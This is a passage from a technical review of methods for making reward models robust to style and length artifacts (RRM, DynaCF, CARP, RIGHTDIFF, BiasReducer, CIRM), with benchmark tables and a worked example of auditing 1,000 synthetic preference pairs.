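Suppose 10 percent of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones begin with "Sure, here is the response:". In the original data, a response with this prefix always wins. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the prompt's own chosen response wins four times, and the chosen responses from the other two prompts lose four times. Counting the original pair, responses with the prefix win five times for every four losses, or 56 percent of the time. The ties also train the model to give the prefix no value.

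The researchers planted this prefix in 10 percent of the chosen responses in their training data and trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM. They then sampled 8 or 64 new responses to each test prompt, added the prefix to between 5 and 50 percent of them at random, and had each reward model pick the best. With 64 responses and a rate of 5 percent, a model that ignores the prefix should pick a prefixed response for about 5 percent of prompts, while a model that always prefers the prefix would pick one for 96 percent. RRM picked prefixed responses less often than the ordinary model, although the paper shows this only in a graph.

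On RewardBench, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. When Lu and colleagues later reran RRM as a baseline for CARP, it lowered some scores.

| RewardBench category | Original study: ordinary | Original study: RRM | Rerun: ordinary | Rerun: RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 | 96.37 | 97.21 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 | 63.37 | 67.98 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 | 89.73 | 80.95 |
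| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 | 82.88 | 91.40 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 | 83.09 | 84.38 |

Only Chat Hard and the average improved in both studies. The rerun used a tenth as much original data and scored each response separately, whereas the original model took both responses as input together. The Reasoning results are also hard to interpret because that category includes the maths pairs that contrast human solutions with GPT-4's.

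Much of RRM's benefit may come from correcting for length. The researchers used each reward model to label training pairs for a chatbot and compared the chatbot's answers with GPT-4's. RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.46 to 52.49 percent, but the unadjusted rate only from 41.07 to 43.31. ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, reached an adjusted rate of 48.29. Leaving out the ties slightly lowered RRM's adjusted win rate, to 51.73, and slightly raised its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, from 8.31 to 8.44.

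RRM also assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is less likely to be true of synthetic negatives. If a model was asked to write a rude or dangerous answer, RRM would label that answer as better than a harmless answer to a different question. The method also doesn't remove artifacts that depend on the prompt, such as word overlap. Its new pairs could strengthen a bias toward responses that share words with the prompt, because a prompt's own responses usually share more words with it than responses to other prompts do.

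### Giving less weight to fragile pairs

Instead of adding pairs, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the influence of pairs that seem to depend on style. Before training, simple rules create altered versions of each chosen response, for example by removing headings, repeated sentences or flattering phrases. During training, the reward model scores these versions against the unchanged rejected response. The weight of the original pair is then

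w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty if the rejected response comes out ahead. Suppose the original margin is 1.2, and it falls to 0.9 without headings and 0.7 without repetition. The changes are 0.3 and 0.5, so s is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

Rules are less likely than a language model to add a recognisable style, but they can still damage the content. DynaCF therefore rejects an altered chat response if it shares less than 55 percent of its tokens with the original. The minimum is 85 percent for maths and 75 percent for code, where all the numbers must also be kept. Shared words don't guarantee the same meaning, since deleting "not" removes only one word. A pair with no valid altered version keeps its full weight.

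On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy on the easy comparisons barely changed (91.3 to 91.1 percent). The hard-comparison results improve on ordinary training, but random guessing would also score 50 percent. Some of the gain could also come from agreeing more often with the wrong labels that Land and Bikel found in these comparisons, because those labels favour concise answers.

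Accuracy on the hard comparisons depended on when Liu and colleagues calculated the weights. Calculating them once before training gave 38.5 percent, worse than no weighting. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2 percent, and updating them more often raised accuracy steadily. A pair's dependence on style therefore seems to change as the model learns, which is a reason not to filter a dataset only once with an untrained model.

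Using the altered responses as extra training pairs also lowered overall accuracy on RM-Bench, from 73.1 percent to 72.6 percent with a small weight on these pairs and to 71.8 percent with a larger one. Both figures were still above the 69.0 percent from ordinary training.

DynaCF has two weaknesses that matter for synthetic data. It alters only the chosen responses, so it would miss a stock phrase that appears only in the rejected ones. It also weights pairs by the change in the margin, regardless of the margin's size. A fall from 5.0 to 4.1 gives a pair the minimum weight of 0.1, even though the chosen response still ranks clearly above the rejected one.

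### Recovering the prompt from the response

CARP gives more influence to pairs in which the chosen response reflects the prompt more clearly than the rejected one does. Lu and colleagues first train a small decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from one of the response. The training data has four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, and three of the four come from different language models. The responses to a prompt differ in style, so the decoder should learn to use what they have in common.

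The decoder's squared error, s, then becomes part of the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected))

A lower error means the response reveals more about its prompt. With a reward-model margin of 1.0, the pair's gradient weight is 0.27 without the second term. If the chosen response has the lower error and the second term is −0.5, the weight rises to 0.38. If the chosen response has the higher error and the term is +0.5, the weight falls to 0.18.

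The decoder ranked the original response above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7 percent of cases. The figure was 79.3 percent with only one response per prompt, and 83.3 percent with one response each for four times as many prompts. Several responses to the same prompt therefore helped more than the same number spread over different prompts. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all the rewrites, so the decoder may partly have been detecting traces of that model.

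The decoder scored 48.7 percent when comparing chosen with rejected responses, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the decoder adds information the human labels don't contain. The score also means that the decoder can't detect a wrong answer that stays on topic, as a good synthetic negative usually does.

Even so, CARP raised accuracy over all RewardBench pairs from 83.22 to 86.83 percent for a 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 85.93 for the rerun of RRM. For a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher, at 75.51 percent to CARP's 74.54. The CARP results use the best-performing value of k, so they may be slightly too high. Safety accuracy fell for both models, from 89.73 to 88.24 percent and from 83.24 to 79.05. A refusal often reveals less about a harmful request than an answer does, so CARP can penalise the right response. The researchers switch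 off the extra term when the chosen response's error is much higher, but this only partly solves the problem.

### Making a judge name the differences

A language-model judge can be trained to explain which differences matter before it gives a verdict. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgment into four steps.

1. The judge lists the differences between the two responses and marks each one as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, while length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
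2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It assesses both responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and picks a winner.

A larger model wrote the training examples. It saw the prompt and the list of differences when it wrote the criteria, but not the responses, which made it harder for the model to invent criteria that suited a response it already preferred. The researchers kept an example only if its verdict matched the label and its quotations appeared in the responses.

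They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. Otherwise, it is the share of reference differences and criteria that the judge's statements match. For example, if the judge matches two of four reference items fully and a third by half, the reward is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Each statement can match only one item, and extra statements don't count, so the judge can't gain by being vague or listing everything.

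The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 86.1 percent on RewardBench and 76.1 percent on RM-Bench. Its average of 81.1 beat the 79.6 of the best proprietary judge in the comparison, but that judge was a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The ablations are more informative than these scores.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
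| Reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Rewards for verdict and reasons added together | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% |
| Full method without the limit on statements | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% |
| Full method without one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% |
| Full method | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict improved the RewardBench score but lowered the RM-Bench score. It also almost doubled the share of correct verdicts without matching reasons. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have thought the judge had simply improved.

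The fall to 5.1 percent is partly expected, because the full method rewards the judge for matching this type of evidence. A judge can also write the right reasons without using them to reach its verdict. The gain on RM-Bench is therefore important additional evidence.

### Editing a finished reward model

A reward model can sometimes be corrected without retraining. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score. It finds a direction in the internal state that varies with a feature such as length or confidence, and reduces the layer's weight along that direction. For each new dataset, the method selects which features to correct without needing the right answers.

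The researchers used controlled rewrites to learn these features, so they added a separate component to capture traces common to all the rewrites. The component improved results on all three benchmarks, which supports the concern that rewriting models add their own artifacts.

BiasReducer raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, 18.0 on a set of pairs in which style conflicts with human preference, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. A baseline that used RRM's training method raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, respectively. But gains on hard comparisons alone can be misleading, because a model can achieve such gains by developing the opposite bias.

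*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three ways of correcting an existing reward model, FsfairX. Two adjust its scores for length. The third is the paper's own method, CIRM. It finds neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes their activity at its median value.

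| Correction | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.43 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| Fixed penalty for length | 82.39 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| Estimated effect of length removed | 59.64 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| CIRM | 88.95 | 49.04 | 71.24 |

Removing the estimated effect of length raised accuracy by 30 points on the hard comparisons but lowered it by 29 on the easy ones, so overall accuracy didn't improve. Length can also be a sign of quality. On RewardBench pairs where the better response was longer, the fixed penalty lowered accuracy from 95.14 to 93.45 percent. CIRM mostly avoided such losses, but its gains were small and inconsistent.

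BiasReducer partly protects against this problem by limiting how much an edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs. The researchers trained two chatbots with an edited reward model and compared them with the same chatbots trained with the original. A Claude judge rated one chatbot's answers slightly higher with the edited model (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and the other's about the same (4.01 against 4.02). Both chatbots also wrote shorter answers with the edited model.

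Benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to how useful a reward model is for training. Shinoda and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model had the best benchmark scores, but a chatbot trained on its labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.63 percent, compared with 41.89 percent for one trained on labels from a 2-billion-parameter model with CIRM.

### Whether cleaner data trains a better model

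The same gap can appear between a dataset's apparent quality and its usefulness. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) studied this with news and sentiment classification in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. A language model generated labelled examples for each of the eight combinations of task and language. Five selection methods then each picked 64 examples from the same pool, and the researchers trained a classifier on each selection plus 64 real examples.

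The audit combined a language-model judge with automatic checks. One check tested whether the label could be predicted from surface features such as length and template phrases. The trained classifier was measured by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each category and averages the results across categories.

| Selection method | Labels the judge accepted | Macro-F1 after training |
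|---|---|---|
| First 64 examples | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Automatic checks, then random choice | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| Automatic checks, then ranking | 90.4% | 0.163 |

The classifier trained on the selection with the most accepted labels performed slightly worse than the one trained on the first 64 examples. Within the eight combinations, the rank correlation between the number of accepted labels and Macro-F1 averaged only 0.04.

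This is weak evidence that audits are useless, because all the classifiers performed poorly and the researchers ran each experiment with only one random seed. If the differences in Macro-F1 were mostly noise, we would expect a correlation near zero. In three combinations, the classifier gave nearly the same result whichever data was selected. Without those three, the rank correlation between the five methods' average scores rose from 0.10 to 0.50. The study also used no preference pairs. Ha Xuan and colleagues' recommendation to report audit results and training results for the same selected data still makes sense.

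### Deciding what to do with 1,000 pairs

The following example is invented. A developer has 1,000 pairs about factual questions and wants to add them to a reward model's training data. They come from three methods:

- 400 pairs contain a right and a wrong answer that the same model gave to the same question. Model A wrote half of these pairs and model B the other half.
- 400 pairs contain a correct answer and a copy into which another model inserted an error.
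- 200 pairs contain a normal answer and one that a model wrote when asked for a bad answer.

The developer reads 50 pairs from each group and runs three checks. The third check uses 300 pairs of right and wrong answers from the chatbot that the reward model will train. The existing reward model ranks 70 percent of these correctly. The developer adds 200 pairs from one group at a time, so the amount of new data is always the same.

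| Check | Sampled mistakes | Inserted errors | Bad on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful labels among 50 pairs | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Label predicted from length and formatting alone | 52% | 68% | 94% |
| Chosen response preferred under a wrong prompt | 53% | 67% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the chatbot's own mistakes after training | 77% | 71% | 65% |

The developer keeps the sampled mistakes. A classifier can tell model A's responses from model B's 93 percent of the time, but each model wrote as many chosen as rejected responses, so knowing which model wrote a response doesn't reveal its label. A reward model trained only on A's pairs ranks 72 percent of B's pairs correctly, compared with 74 percent for one trained on the same number of pairs from both models. That difference could easily be due to chance. One doubtful label in 50 suggests about eight in the whole group. Item statistics can help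 the developer decide which pairs to read first.

The pairs made by inserting errors need repair. Most of their labels are right, but the wrong answers are about 30 percent longer, and the gain in accuracy from 70 to 71 percent amounts to only three test pairs. The developer has one model rewrite both answers in every pair to the same length and format, so that both carry traces of rewriting. Reviewers then check that the intended error is still there and that the rewrite added no others. They reject 48 pairs. For the remaining 352, length and formatting predict the label only 53 percent of the time, and adding 200 of them raises accuracy on the chatbot's mistakes to 75 percent. The developer keeps all 352 because of this gain, since their cleaner appearance would not have justified using them if accuracy had stayed at 71 percent.

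The developer discards the 200 answers written to be bad. About 18 percent of their labels are doubtful, and training on them made the reward model worse. Rewriting the answers could hide the careless tone, but someone would still have to check every label, and many of them contain no specific mistake to learn from. Sampling 200 new mistakes from the chatbot is probably less work.

This leaves 752 pairs, minus any mislabelled ones the developer finds. The developer has already used the 300 test pairs to help decide which data to keep, so testing the final reward model requires a new set of the chatbot's mistakes.
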